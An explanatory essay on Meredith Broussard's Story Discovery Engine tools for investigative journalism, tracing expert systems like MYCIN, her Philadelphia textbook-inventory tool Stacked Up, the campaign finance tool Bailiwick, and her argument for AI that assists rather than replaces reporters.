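# Meredith Broussard's Story Discovery Engine and her case for AI that assists people

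## Expert systems and data reporting before 2011

Meredith Broussard, a data journalist and professor at New York University, built two AI tools between 2011 and 2017 to help reporters find investigative stories. She called their common design the Story Discovery Engine. The software applies rules to public data and displays the result so that a reporter can spot a story. Broussard adapted the design from expert systems, an older kind of AI program designed to reach an expert's conclusions, but she left the conclusions to the reporter.

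Broussard studied computer science and English literature, then worked as a computer scientist in the telecom industry, first on the AI of the 1990s and later on internet technology. In her doctoral thesis, *Investigating AI*, Broussard (2025) recalls quitting the industry for journalism and starting out in features in 2000. She didn't know then that newsrooms paid people to do what was called computer-assisted reporting. Around 2011 she came across a newer name, data journalism, for finding stories in numbers and telling stories with them. She took it up as a freelancer and got a university post in it in 2013.

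### How an expert system works

An expert system is an AI program that applies rules drawn from human experts' knowledge to the facts of a case. A well-known example is MYCIN, which a group at Stanford University developed in the 1970s to advise doctors on drugs for serious infections. In *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984) divide such a program into two main parts. The knowledge base holds facts and associations about the subject, which in MYCIN are mostly if-then rules. The inference engine is the general-purpose code that applies those rules to a case. Because the two parts are separate, the builders can add or correct a rule without rewriting everything else.

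To build an expert system, someone first had to get the rules from an expert. The historian Thomas Haigh explains in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, that a "knowledge engineer" interviewed experts, drafted rules and ran them against test cases. When the program got a case wrong, the engineer traced the chain of rules behind the mistake and asked the expert what should change.

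One of MYCIN's rules is roughly that if an organism is gram-negative (the result of a standard laboratory staining test), is rod-shaped and grows without oxygen, there is suggestive evidence, with a weight of 0.6 (1 would be certainty), that it is *Bacteroides*. MYCIN mostly worked backwards from a goal. To find out whether a patient's organism was *Bacteroides*, it looked for rules with that conclusion, found this one, and checked each of the three conditions by using another rule or asking the doctor. Once it had enough evidence, it recommended a treatment, and it could explain its reasoning if the doctor asked. The opening instructions in *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* (1978) present the program to the doctor as an adviser on the choice of therapy.

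### Why expert systems lost favour

Ambitions for expert systems grew in the 1980s. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford computer scientist most closely associated with them, held that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a capable professional's decisions, and companies saw a way to replace scarce and expensive staff. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, puts typical estimates of the investment in 1985 alone at about $1 billion. The most prominent example was XCON, which the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used to turn a customer's requirements into a configuration for the factory. The first release had 480 rules. DEC claimed that XCON and a related system saved the company more than $40 million a year.

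The boom was over by the end of the decade. In 2014 Broussard wrote that expert systems "never really took off", partly because the human brain is already good at making decisions and handles uncertainty and complicated situations better than a machine does. In the thesis, Broussard gives another reason for the decline, that computer scientists came to see human knowledge as too complex to capture in a simple set of rules.

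The first explanation is hard to reconcile with a 1979 experiment. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues gave the same written summaries of ten difficult meningitis cases to MYCIN, five infectious-disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. Eight outside specialists then rated all the prescriptions, along with the treatment the patients had actually received, without knowing that one of the prescribers was a program. They judged MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable 65% of the time, compared with an average of 55.5% for the five faculty members.

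The test used only ten cases, and it covered a small part of what doctors do, because people had already examined the patients and written up the findings. But the cases involved plenty of uncertainty. The laboratory smear had shown no organism in six of them, and the program still performed about as well as specialists.

MYCIN made good decisions, but that was not enough to get it into hospitals. In *Major Lessons from This Work* (1984), Buchanan and Shortliffe recall that they intended from the start to test the program on the wards. They never did, and they retired its infectious disease knowledge base in 1978. Senator points to a more general obstacle: diagnosis is a small part of a doctor's job, so a machine that diagnoses well saves the doctor relatively little work.

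"Never really took off" is also a bit strong for business, where *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found published records of 440 systems in use. A survey of publications presumably favors successful systems. Broussard's phrase is fair, though, when measured against what investors expected. Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, reports that a market forecast at $4 billion turned out to be an order of magnitude smaller. More surprisingly, Gill concluded that companies dropped many of their systems for reasons that were neither technical nor economic: users did not accept them, developers left, nobody managed the handover from building to maintenance, or the company's priorities changed.

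Haigh's history in Communications of the ACM emphasizes the skills and upkeep that expert systems required. Companies that bought software to automate expertise had to hire new experts to maintain it. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems and their rules, a team few other firms could afford.

Broussard's second explanation fits this evidence better. Senator, an AI researcher, writes that people came to recognise several weaknesses in expert systems, including unreliable results at the edge of their subject, a lack of common sense and an inability to learn as the world changed. The cost of upkeep is partly the same problem, because people have to keep rewriting the rules when knowledge keeps changing. But complexity does not explain every failure. Gill's evidence suggests that a working system could still be abandoned because the person who understood it had moved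 to another job.

Senator notes that rule processing reappeared as an ordinary feature of Oracle and other database products. Broussard later used it in much the same form, writing a reporter's rules as database logic.

### Reporters and their data

Reporters had meanwhile spent decades finding stories with computers, mostly without AI. *Computational Journalism* (Cohen, Hamilton and Turner, 2011) traces the practice to the late 1960s, when a few reporters led by Philip Meyer of Knight Newspapers adopted sampling and correlation from the social sciences. In the 1970s Elliot Jaspin of the *Providence Journal* began obtaining government databases and matching one against another. He found convicted drug dealers driving school buses, and local officials who had given themselves discounts on their property tax.

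A match of this kind is only a lead that someone has to check, because public records seldom include a date of birth or Social Security number, and the same name in two databases may belong to two people. Cohen and colleagues observe that researchers tend to look for trends across a whole data set, while journalists look for the few unusual items that might point to a story. For example, a reporter who plots schools' test scores against their students' family income may care most about the outliers, some of which have turned out to result from cheating by teachers and administrators.

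Expert systems were also built for investigative reporting. The anthropologist Robert Benfer described one called MUckraker in 1991. The same year, Benfer, Brent and Furbee (1991) explained in *Expert systems* how to build such programs for limited fields of knowledge, with many examples from their own work in the social sciences. MUckraker followed the classical pattern and was meant to advise reporters on how to carry out an investigation, much as MYCIN advised doctors on prescriptions. Such advice can help a reporter who already has something to investigate, but finding an odd entry in a city's records is a different task.

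Hamilton and Turner (2009), in *Accountability Through Algorithm*, wanted software to do that job. Their report came out of a summer workshop where journalists, computer scientists and social scientists, Meyer among them, discussed how to sustain watchdog reporting while newspapers were losing money and staff. They defined computational journalism as the use of algorithms, data and social science methods to help journalism hold institutions to account. Broussard later adopted this definition.

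Hamilton and Turner proposed, among other things, a data alert for beat reporters, who cover one subject or place continuously. Some cities already published daily figures on many aspects of local life, far more than anyone could read. A reporter would set bounds on the values that mattered, and the software would send an alert when a figure crossed them, when a trend appeared, or when a particular person or address turned up in the data. Hamilton and Turner expected the best algorithms to yield "leads, hunches, and anomalies to investigate", which reporters would then follow up to find the story behind the pattern. They also expected some hunches to be wrong, because public data can be imprecise and misleading. The tools did not yet exist, and Hamilton and Turner said it was too early to demonstrate any effect.

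### What a veteran reporter knows

A data alert depends on somebody knowing where to set the bounds, and Broussard took up a similar problem. An experienced beat reporter has both formal knowledge, the laws and policies that set out how things ought to work, and informal knowledge, the rules of thumb about where things usually go wrong. A newcomer to the beat lacks both and can look up only the formal kind.

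Broussard uses disaster relief as an example. An experienced reporter expects that someone will misspend part of the money sent to a disaster area, and looks for evidence of it. A new reporter could read every regulation on relief spending and still not think to check the accounts.

Broussard writes that an investigative story often begins when a reporter perceives a conflict between "what is" and "what should be". Laws and policies describe what should be, and they can often be restated as logical rules. Public data show what is, as far as the records are accurate. Informal knowledge helps to decide which comparisons are worth making. Broussard planned to draw some of the high-level rules from an experienced reporter, much as knowledge engineers had done with doctors, and then run them over the data for a whole public system. The reporter would see the result as a picture of one site within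 it, such as a single school. Broussard (2015), in *Artificial Intelligence for Investigative Reporting*, describes the software as augmenting a reporter's ability to sort through data and identify possible stories.

This plan is in some tension with her account of why expert systems failed. If human knowledge is too complex for rules, a reporter's instincts should be too. But the rules in this plan need to capture only enough of the veteran's knowledge to give someone a place to start. Mistakes are also less serious, since a bad lead wastes an afternoon, while a bad prescription could harm a patient. A missing rule is harder to notice because it produces no lead, so nobody learns of the story the software missed.

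### Deciding, advising and displaying

How much an incomplete rule matters depends on the role of the machine that applies it. XCON made decisions. DEC sent XCON's configurations to manufacturing and eliminated a lengthy process of review and testing. MYCIN and MUckraker made recommendations that the doctor or reporter could accept or reject. A Story Discovery Engine also applies rules, but it displays evidence instead of recommending a conclusion. It may show that a school appears to fall short of a standard, but it does not determine whether the shortfall is real, what caused it or whether it is worth a story.

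The choice of a program's role is largely separate from the choice of technique, as MYCIN's history illustrates. According to Buchanan and Shortliffe, the Stanford group first had in mind a program that would monitor doctors' prescriptions and warn when one looked inappropriate. Such a monitor would compare what is with what should be, so it was closer to Broussard's idea than the consultation program they built. Either program would have needed an expert's knowledge of antibiotics, but the monitor would also have had to draw data from three separate hospital computers. With the consultation program, doctors typed in the facts, so the group did not have to link the machines.

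The distinctions between displaying evidence, advising and deciding do not always hold in practice. If a busy doctor accepts every recommendation without reading it, the system is in effect making the decisions. Displaying evidence also involves judgment, because someone chose the data and wrote the rules, and those choices determine what a reporter sees.

Broussard's tools are human-in-the-loop systems. Unlike autonomous systems, they rely on a person for some of the judgments needed to reach a result. In her thesis, Broussard says she moved from the expert system to her own design by realising that, in journalism, the machine does not have to reach a conclusion by itself and only has to present the data in a way that lets a reporter investigate. She first tried the idea with Stacked Up, a tool for investigating the supply of textbooks in Philadelphia's public schools.

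## The Philadelphia textbook investigation, 2011 to 2015

Stacked Up grew out of homework that Broussard's son had in first grade. He had to list natural resources, and when she suggested oil, gas and coal, he told her they were wrong because the teacher's list had not included them. In an article for The Atlantic, Broussard (2014) recalls worrying about third grade, when he would start taking the Pennsylvania System of School Assessment (PSSA), the state's standardized test. She had once taught an SAT preparation course, so she looked for a strategy for beating the PSSA as well.

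After six months of building software, visiting schools and talking to teachers and students, Broussard decided that the way to do well on standardized tests was to read the textbook. The three companies behind most of the tests also published textbooks, and students earned points for explaining things the way the books did. A 2009 question asked third-graders to write down a three-digit even number and explain how they arrived at it. One child gave a correct answer without the explanation the graders wanted, and earned one point out of two. Everyday Math, the McGraw-Hill curriculum used in most of the city's elementary schools, covered that explanation in detail.

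This led her to a question she might be able to answer with data, which was whether Philadelphia's public schools had the books and other materials their pupils needed to learn what was on the state tests. In her thesis, Broussard says she also asked how much it would cost to supply whatever a school lacked, following the approach of solutions journalism, which covers possible remedies as well as problems.

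When Broussard asked which curriculum each school used, an administrator told her that no list existed and that the district did not know whether schools had all the books they needed. District policy required every school to record its books in a database called the Textbook Storage System, and Broussard offered to infer each school's curriculum from the titles in it. According to The Philadelphia Citizen's *The Mystery of the Missing Textbooks*, she took curriculum information and book prices from the district's website.

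Broussard needed at least 15 data sets for the investigation. In an interview for *Putting the Data Science Into Journalism*, in Communications of the ACM, she said that one reporter can generally analyze one data set, and that a team of a reporter, an analyst and an editor can usually handle two or three. No existing software could do the calculation, so three developers spent six months building Stacked Up, which had 43,000 lines of code.

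### How the rule worked

The software compared the books a school should have had with its actual enrollment and recorded stock. The district's recommended curriculum named the materials for each grade and subject, and each pupil needed a copy. The software then gave the reporter a page about one school, with its test scores, its books and the cost of any shortfall.

Broussard described the central rule in an article for the journal Digital Journalism, published online in November 2014 and in an issue in 2015. The program uses nested loops to go through each school, each grade in that school, each core subject in that grade, and each item of material the subject requires. For each item, it compares the number of copies with the number of pupils. If there are fewer copies than pupils, the school has a shortage of that item.

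In this example with invented numbers, a school has 60 fourth graders, and the reading curriculum requires a textbook and a workbook for each. The inventory lists 60 textbooks but only 42 workbooks.

| Required item | Pupils | Copies on record | Shortfall | Invented price | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 60 | 60 | 0 | $80 | $0 |
| Workbook | 60 | 42 | 18 | $15 | $270 |

The school has enough textbooks but is 18 workbooks short, and buying the missing ones would cost $270. The program checks each item separately, which matters because extra textbooks would not help the 18 children without workbooks. A combined count would show only that the school has 102 of the 120 books it needs, or 85%, which sounds tolerable.

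The same calculation gives a much worse result for Tilden Middle School, in Southwest Philadelphia. In 2012–13 Tilden had 117 eighth-graders and, on record, 42 copies of its reading textbook, *Elements of Literature*. The missing 75 copies, at $114.75 each, would have cost $8,606.25. Tilden's book allowance that year was $30.30 per pupil for all subjects, or about $3,545 for the whole eighth grade. Spent entirely on this textbook, that would have bought 30 copies.

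Some of the software's standards came from reporting rather than written policy. Broussard based the standard of at least one textbook and one workbook per pupil in each class on her school visits and interviews with teachers. This standard is sensible, but it affects what the software counts as a shortage. A teacher who kept one classroom set for several classes to share would appear to be short of books, as would a teacher who had plenty of copies of a different textbook.

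Stacked Up produced a page about the school but did not recommend what to do, whereas an expert system working from the same data would have ended with advice, perhaps to order 18 workbooks. Broussard describes Stacked Up as a single analysis that produces dozens of data visualizations, each of which can lead to a story once a reporter brings some knowledge of the subject to it. The program had no rules for the questions different reporters might ask, such as whether a delivery of the 18 missing workbooks had gone astray or why a school a mile away had plenty.

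### What the inventory showed

Broussard calculated that in 2012–13 the average school had only 27% of the books in the district's recommended curriculum. At least ten schools had no books on record. Supplying all the missing books would have cost $68 million.

The district did buy textbooks, spending $111 million on them from 2008 to 2013. But a school can reuse a textbook only while the state's standards stay the same, and Broussard writes that Pennsylvania's had changed every year for at least a decade. After 2012–13, the schools' textbook allowance fell to zero.

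### Missing books or missing records

The 27% figure is only as reliable as the inventory, and Broussard found errors in the inventory when she visited the Academy at Palumbo, a magnet school in South Philadelphia. Her printout listed zero copies of a calculus textbook that the school had supposedly chosen. Brian Cohen, a math teacher, took her to the department's book closet, a corner of a locked office, where they found a box of 24 brand-new copies. On the way they had met the calculus teacher, who now had enough copies of a different textbook for her class. A friend had helped her get them from a school that had closed, and Broussard's printout didn't list them.

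Palumbo therefore had two sets of calculus books, even though the records showed a shortage. A reporter who published the recorded zero would have been wrong. The new books sitting in a locked office were still worth reporting, but the reporter had to go to the school to learn about them.

The district did not enforce its policy on using the inventory software. Stephen Spence, the official responsible for opening and closing schools, told Broussard that principals preferred their own systems. Each principal sent him a checklist with a box to tick if the school had all the books it needed, and he entered the answers in a spreadsheet. Fernando Gallard, the district's spokesman, told The Philadelphia Citizen that the district did not use the database. Budget cuts had also eliminated many of the assistants who might have counted the books. If the database listed no books for a school, the school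 might have had none or might have lacked the staff to enter them.

In a similar case a few years earlier, Superintendent Arlene Ackerman ordered physical checks after teenagers told her they had no books, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Phila. schools have textbooks, can't find them* (2008). Most of the high schools had enough books. In some, teachers did not know where the books were, so their students went without. Three or four schools had problems that seriously concerned Ackerman. She blamed the lack of a central tracking system and promised one by the spring.

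Students can't use books locked in an office, but those books make a large difference to the cost estimate, because a school that finds 24 lost books doesn't have to buy them. Broussard acknowledges that her $68 million estimate could be too high, but thinks it is more likely to be much too low. She has some reason to think so, since a book on record may be lost, decades out of date or, as one student complained, covered in obscene drawings. But the error she describes in most detail, at Palumbo, made the shortage look worse than it was. The method is also somewhat circular. Where Broussard inferred a school's curriculum from its inventory, she relied on the same doubtful records to determine both which books the school needed and which it had.

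Visits to a handful of schools could show whether a particular lead was sound, but not how much the records overstated or understated the number of books. Counting the books on the shelves at a random sample of schools would have shown that.

To get the books counted, Broussard and a team from a civic hackathon worked out how volunteers could scan a school's books with Bookcrawler, a $1.99 phone app meant for personal libraries, and send the results to the district. Broussard would then load them into Stacked Up. A parents' group could scan a whole school in a day. About a year after she showed officials the two tools, the Citizen found that the officials had taken little interest in either.

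Gallard accepted that the cost figures could be useful, but he said anyone raising money for a school should ask the principal what it needed most, which might be paper. His objection is fair, because Stacked Up could use its book data to calculate the cost of a shortage but could not compare that need with the school's other needs.

### Surplus books and a new inventory

In March 2015 a Philadelphia Inquirer column, *In cash-strapped School District, a hidden treasure trove of books* (2015), publicly embarrassed the district over its record-keeping. It described thousands of unused books in the basement of the district's headquarters, some still in shrink-wrap, and thousands more at Bok High School, which had closed in 2013. The district replied that it had a surplus, not a shortage. In the Inquirer's *Warehoused books spur a world of comment* (2015), Gallard said he had looked into complaints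 about missing textbooks for years and found them either largely untrue or easy to fix. He added that sending books from Bok to other schools had saved more than $2 million. Jerry Jordan, the head of the teachers' union, asked sarcastically whether teachers were imagining that they had no books.

Classrooms can lack textbooks even when surplus copies sit in a basement. The district could not rule out such shortages because it still had no comprehensive inventory, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Amid the stacks of textbooks, aiming to turn the page* (2015) pointed out. The books from the closed schools do not refute Broussard's 27%, since those schools were still open in 2012–13, the year her data cover.

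Broussard counts the social impact of her stories as part of the case for the prototype. The district changed its practices, and the most detailed account is in the Pennsylvania Auditor General's *Performance Audit* (2016). The auditors found that when the district closed 23 schools in June 2013, it relied on inventories by staff who had just learned that their schools were closing, and it had no way to check those inventories. Hundreds of thousands of books sat in storage for about two years, and some had to be thrown away because the roof at Bok leaked.

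In 2015 the district bought 14 refurbished scanners, and volunteers helped catalog the surplus. That August it opened an online Textbook Storage System to every school. It also planned end-of-year audits at randomly selected schools, in which a team would go from room to room comparing the records with the books, a check that Broussard's estimate had lacked. The auditors called the plans encouraging but could not say whether they worked, because the district had introduced them after the period their own audit covered.

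It is hard to tell how much of this was due to Broussard. The commission that ran the schools voted in December 2014 to hire a company to inventory the stored books, five months after her Atlantic article and three months before the newspaper columns. That timing is consistent with her work having some influence. But the auditors did not mention Stacked Up in their finding on textbooks, and the warehouse full of books from 23 closed schools would have justified an inventory without her work.

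Broussard recalls in her thesis that some University of Pennsylvania students later tried to turn the textbook technology into a product for school districts.

### Books and test scores

Stacked Up compared the number of books with the number of pupils, but did not test whether more books would raise scores. Broussard's stories still depend on the idea that they would. According to the project's entry in the resource library of Investigative Reporters and Editors, a journalists' association (IRE, 2013), the tests match the publishers' textbooks, so students without the right books will not do well even if they want to. Tilden seems to fit this reasoning, as its eighth-graders averaged 29.4% in reading, compared with 57.9% across the district.

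But schools that are short of books are usually short of other things too. Holden (2016), in *Buy the Book?*, notes that if textbook shortages go together with local poverty, the poverty may be causing the low scores. Holden adds that there are almost no data on how many textbooks American schools hold, so researchers cannot calculate even a simple correlation. Broussard's data are therefore unusual, though flawed. The lack of data also weakens her suggestion that the same software could find book shortages in any other city, because the software would need an inventory to work on.

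Holden used a legal settlement in California to get around the problem. The state gave schools a one-time payment of $96.90 per student for textbooks if their test scores fell below a fixed cutoff. Schools just below and just above the cutoff were much alike except for the money, so a difference in their later scores was probably due to the money.

In elementary schools the payment raised scores by about 0.07 of a standard deviation, enough to move a child from the 50th percentile to roughly the 53rd. Holden found no significant effect in middle and high schools, but those estimates were about five times less precise, so they are little help in judging the effect on a school like Tilden. The elementary result is also open to doubt because schools below the cutoff were already doing slightly better in 2004, before the money arrived. This may have been because some had begun to act on news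 of the settlement.

A gain of that size is good value for less than $100 a student, but it would not close a gap like Tilden's. In 2014 Broussard wrote that students without access to textbooks can't achieve passing scores. She was more cautious when she told the Citizen that a full set of books would not magically raise results, since schools would still need paper, pencils, copiers and lunch. The California evidence supports her more cautious claim.

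### An estimate of fifty stories

Stacked Up was meant to help reporters find stories, and Broussard wrote several from it herself, including the Atlantic article. In the journal article, she estimates that the tool could produce 50 stories, based on ten story prompts she wrote in half an hour.

Broussard got ten story ideas in half an hour, which is fast, but she had designed the tool and already knew the subject well. She might have come up with several of them from a plain spreadsheet. She had no comparison group of reporters working without the software, so it is impossible to say how much it helped. An idea also has to be checked before it can become a story. Palumbo's missing calculus books, for example, would have seemed an excellent idea until somebody opened the box and found them.

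The blind comparison of MYCIN with doctors in 1979 was a stronger test. In a comparable trial of Stacked Up, some reporters new to the education beat could have used the tool while others worked from the raw data. Editors could then have judged the story ideas without knowing who had used the software, and the reporters could have visited the schools to see which ideas held up.

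## Campaign finance and the case for the reporter's judgment, 2014 to 2018

When Broussard gave talks about Stacked Up, people kept asking her whether a Story Discovery Engine was a machine that spits out story ideas. She told them it wasn't, and in her interview with Communications of the ACM she added that nobody would want such a machine. Only some of her reasons for leaving the choice of story to a reporter depended on what computers could do at the time.

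### Why the reporter chooses

One reason was that an experienced reporter can judge in moments whether a set of figures contains news, while Broussard thought that coding the same judgment would take years. A developer with a small budget therefore does better to automate data sorting, which is slow for people and quick for computers. In *Making Artificial Intelligence Work for Investigative Journalism*, Stray (2019) explains that the code would be hard to write because the factors that make facts newsworthy are "deeply sociopolitical".

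A team from Northwestern University and the Washington Post partly achieved this soon afterwards. *Generating Location-Based News Leads for National Politics Reporting* (Diakopoulos, Dong and colleagues, 2020) describes their tool, Lead Locator, which ranks American counties by how promising they look as places for a reporter to interview voters. It uses a file of about 190 million registered voters and scores each county on novelty, political relevance and magnitude.

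Novelty is the county's distance from the average, measured in standard deviations. In a hypothetical state where county turnout averages 50% with a standard deviation of 6 points, a county with 62% turnout scores 2. Political relevance includes close results and whether a county has switched parties, and magnitude is the county's population. The software adds up the weighted scores, ranks the counties and writes a short tip sheet on why each might be worth a visit.

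So a team can code a rough version of news judgment. But reporters had told the designers they also wanted places without much recent coverage and a reason to run the story now, and the three scores measure neither. The team also set the measures and weights for each tip sheet by hand, so people still did much of the judging, but before the software ran.

Broussard's second reason was that computers are "insufficiently creative". She told the magazine that a human journalist can work out what is wrong with a situation and put the facts in context, and a computer can't. This is out of date if it means that software can't produce story ideas at all. Broussard accepts in her thesis that generative AI produces them, though she calls them mediocre. Her remaining objection is to their quality, which could change with each new model.

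She also drew on the principle that quantitative methods should augment people, not replace them, which the political scientists Justin Grimmer and Brandon Stewart put forward in writing about the computer analysis of political texts. This is good advice as long as people contribute something the method lacks, but she needs her other arguments to show what that is. A newsroom might also want a person to be responsible for what it publishes, however good the software became, but that reason doesn't depend on people being better than software at judging stories.

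Her most durable argument is that a reporter still has to investigate each lead. Conditions differ between schools and between campaigns, so two similar leads may turn out to be different stories. At Palumbo, for example, more sophisticated software would have found the same shortage of calculus books, because the mistake was in the inventory records. Stray points out that journalists also need very high accuracy, or extensive manual checking, to avoid the risk of libel.

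This argument would still hold if AI improved greatly, as long as some of the evidence is in locked offices or known only to people who have to be persuaded to talk. But it supports less than Broussard wanted, because it shows that a person has to check a lead, and a machine could still have picked that lead.

### Moving to another beat

Broussard suspected that the design would work for any area of public affairs with plenty of public data. To test this, she used a research fellowship from the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University to build Bailiwick, a tool for covering campaign finance in the 2016 US election. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) publishes what federal candidates and political committees report raising and spending, which is more data than most reporters can get through.

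Broussard began by identifying the leading campaign finance data reporters in the country and interviewing several of them at length at the annual conference of the National Institute for Computer-Assisted Reporting. She asked how they worked, which tools they used and which they wished they had. She also asked about the stories they had written and picked out the most common types, rather than collecting rules as a knowledge engineer would have.

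Next she drew up a visual scheme of the people and organizations that mattered in those stories and matched each one to the fields where it appeared in several campaign data sets. By joining the data sets, Bailiwick let a reporter start with a candidate and see which political action committees (PACs) and super PACs were supporting that candidate, which groups were opposing, and how much each side had spent. (A super PAC can raise unlimited sums but has to spend them independently of the candidate.)

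The tool covered more than 4,000 candidates and 17,000 political committees. It collected small updates from the FEC every night and replaced all its FEC data once a week. By January 1, 2017, it held 94.2 million records. It could also alert a reporter to a new filing in a race, a simple form of the data alert that Hamilton and Turner had proposed in 2009.

Most of the displays were ordinary charts. StateScoop's *Campaign finance tracker simplifies funding data* gives the example of California's 2016 Senate race, where Bailiwick showed $9.4 million for Kamala Harris's campaign and $2.9 million for Loretta Sanchez's. Broussard's favorite example seems to have been the Trump campaign's spending on hats. In an email interview in October 2016, she told her New York University colleague Joshua Tucker that the campaign had spent $1.9 million on them, up from $1.5 million in August, and that she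 would love someone to write about it.

The hat spending shows how the design changed when it was applied to campaign finance. Stacked Up could measure a shortfall against a standard, but no policy sets how many hats a presidential campaign should buy. Bailiwick could display the spending, but the reporter had to judge whether it was odd, funny, or a clue to how the campaign worked. Broussard's earlier account of a conflict between "what is" and "what should be" fits this kind of story only loosely.

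### The private jet story

Bailiwick's best-documented success came while Broussard was presenting it at a symposium at Stanford. Jason Clampet, the founder of the travel news site Skift, was in the audience and opened the tool on his laptop. By the end of the Q&A, he had found a story idea about politicians' travel expenses and assigned it to a writer.

The article reported that Trump's campaign had spent more than $5.9 million on flights with TAG Air, his own private jet service. Skift used Bailiwick to find patterns in the candidates' travel spending, then confirmed the details in FEC filings. Hillary Clinton's campaign had spent about twice as much on private flights, $11.9 million, so a program that ranked candidates by travel spending would have put her first. But Skift noted that, although presidential campaigns had run up large private jet bills before, paying millions to the candidate's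 own company was new.

This supports Broussard's view that a reporter brings knowledge that the data lack. Some of that knowledge could become a rule, though the difficult part is thinking of the rule the first time. Once somebody has noticed the payments to TAG Air, a developer could match every campaign's suppliers against a list of companies its candidate owns, and the software would flag the next case without a travel editor's help.

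In her thesis, Broussard writes that use by editors and journalists validated Bailiwick's effectiveness, which is a generous reading of the evidence. Twenty-five student journalists in her political reporting classes were using the tool, and the Skift article does show that someone other than Broussard could quickly find a publishable story with it. That is better evidence than her estimate that Stacked Up could yield 50 stories. But Clampet had just heard Broussard explain Bailiwick, and nobody knows what he would have found in an hour with the FEC's own website.

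### A machine that suggests stories

After dozens of conversations about machines that produce story ideas, Broussard began to wonder whether she could build one. By October 2016 she and her collaborators had a proof of concept for an automated story suggestion feature in Bailiwick. She told Tucker that it was unfinished and that she hoped to have it ready before the 2018 election.

This is hard to reconcile with her remark that nobody would want such a machine. With the feature switched on, Bailiwick would have given advice, as MYCIN did, rather than only displaying evidence, and a reporter would no longer have had to notice the hats.

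Broussard was evidently more flexible about automation than her statements about creativity suggest. She was willing to automate story suggestions if she could get the feature to work, so her objection was at least partly practical. Reporters would still have decided whether an idea was any good and done the reporting. PollyBot, by contrast, wrote and published thousands of news stories from election forecasts without a reporter. The Online News Association (2016) put PollyBot and the Story Discovery Engine in the same conference session, so fully automatic publication was a real alternative when she was building Bailiwick.

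Looking back in the thesis, Broussard distinguishes more firmly between the tool's role and the reporter's. She writes that a Story Discovery Engine "does not explicitly suggest a story" but combines data and visualizations in a way that triggers the reporter's own creativity. This accurately describes the tools she finished, but it leaves out the one she was trying to build in 2016.

### From two tools to a general rule

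Broussard drew on her experience with the tools to make a broader argument in her 2018 book *Artificial Unintelligence*. Bailiwick appears in the penultimate chapter, "Third-Wave AI". In the introduction, she describes the project, with some irony, as an attempt to repair the American campaign finance system by building software, and calls it "good but not popular". She writes that the software worked, though not as expected, and that its demise was instructive.

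In *Artificial Unintelligence*, Broussard recommends building systems that assist people instead of replacing them. According to Heath's (2021) review of the book in the International Journal of Communication, she argues that people and computers are more effective together, each doing what they do best, than either is alone. She offers this as a remedy for technochauvinism, her word for the assumption that technological solutions are better than other kinds.

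Broussard's reasoning rests partly on edge cases, the unusual cases that a system's designers did not plan for. In a passage quoted in *Edge Cases* (2021), from the teacher's blog Potions for Muggles, she writes that automation will deal with much of the mundane work but "it won't handle the edge cases". She argues that designers should plan from the start for people to finish those by hand. If designers assume that the technology will handle them, nobody does the work.

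Bailiwick and Stacked Up were both built around that expectation. It suits journalism unusually well, because an edge case that most businesses would treat as a nuisance left over by the software may be the story for an investigative reporter. Software can be very good at finding a number far from the average, as Lead Locator does, but people are more useful when the number looks ordinary and the circumstances are strange, as with a jet bill that was only half the size of the opponent's.

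The boundary between what machines can handle and what people must do also moves. The teacher behind Potions for Muggles agreed with Broussard about edge cases but expected automated tutors to handle more of them as the systems improved. A rule that leaves edge cases to people is therefore little help in predicting how many there will be in ten years.

The broader claim, that a person and a computer together do better than either alone, may hold for some tasks and fail for others. Broussard's projects did not test it, and neither did the 1979 trial of MYCIN, in which no doctor worked on a case with the program.

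### Who keeps the tool running

Stray argued that AI is hard to use in investigative reporting because each investigation tends to pose its own problem. Training data rarely exists, and a newsroom that pays for a complex model can't spread the cost over later stories, because the next story needs a different model. Much of the relevant data is also in private or government hands, so reporters have to collect it, negotiate for it or buy it. Stray thought AI would be most useful in the near term for data preparation tasks such as extracting facts from different kinds of documents or working out which records in two databases refer to the same person.

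The Story Discovery Engine avoids some of this. It runs on rules, so it needs no training data, and it uses records that are already public. Above all, Broussard built each tool for a whole beat, so the same joined data could supply stories about hats, jets and many other subjects, and the cost per story would fall with each one. Diakopoulos and colleagues make a similar case for Lead Locator, expecting to spread the engineering effort over a long period of use.

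Reusing the engine on a different beat is harder. The general method carried over from textbooks to campaign finance, but Broussard had to do new interviews, draw up a new scheme and join new data. Bailiwick took a year to plan and build, which she considered fast for such complex software on such a limited budget.

Bailiwick also had to stay in use long enough to justify the work put into it. In the last weeks of the 2016 campaign, Broussard told Tucker that little time remained for long investigations, which would have to wait for the next election. In mid-2017, before that election, the FEC changed the format of its data feed and Broussard shut Bailiwick down. The tool was meant to speed up investigative reporting, but it had been available mainly for what she called "quick-hit financial stories".

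Broussard has a good answer to Stray on the cost of building a tool but a weaker one on the cost of maintaining it. Digital Equipment Corporation had needed a large team to maintain its expert systems. Bailiwick depended largely on Broussard, who had written most of the code, and on her university, which covered the operating expenses. She had published only the front end, the part users see, so an outsider could not simply have taken over the rest.

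Newer technology may change these costs. Stanford HAI's *A Trustworthy AI Assistant for Investigative Journalists* describes DataTalk, a tool that lets anyone type a question about federal campaign finance into a chat window and get an answer within seconds. The Baltimore Banner has begun using it on the log of the city's non-emergency calls. A chat window can make many of the custom displays that Broussard's team had to build unnecessary, although somebody still has to keep the data up to date. The reporter also has to think of a question, whereas a newcomer might have noticed the hats in a chart without ever thinking to ask about them.

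### Deferring to the machine

A well-known weakness of human-in-the-loop design is automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output over other evidence or their own judgment. Researchers usually distinguish errors of commission, in which someone follows a machine's bad advice, from errors of omission, in which someone misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. If a reporter is prone to either, leaving the decision to the reporter offers less protection than it seems to.

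In the law review article *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) criticize the habit of dividing work according to what people and machines are each supposed to do better. Engineers call this approach MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at", and it closely resembles Broussard's advice that each should play to its strengths. Crootof and colleagues warn policymakers against carelessly placing a human in the loop, and want them to consider which of many possible roles the person is there to perform.

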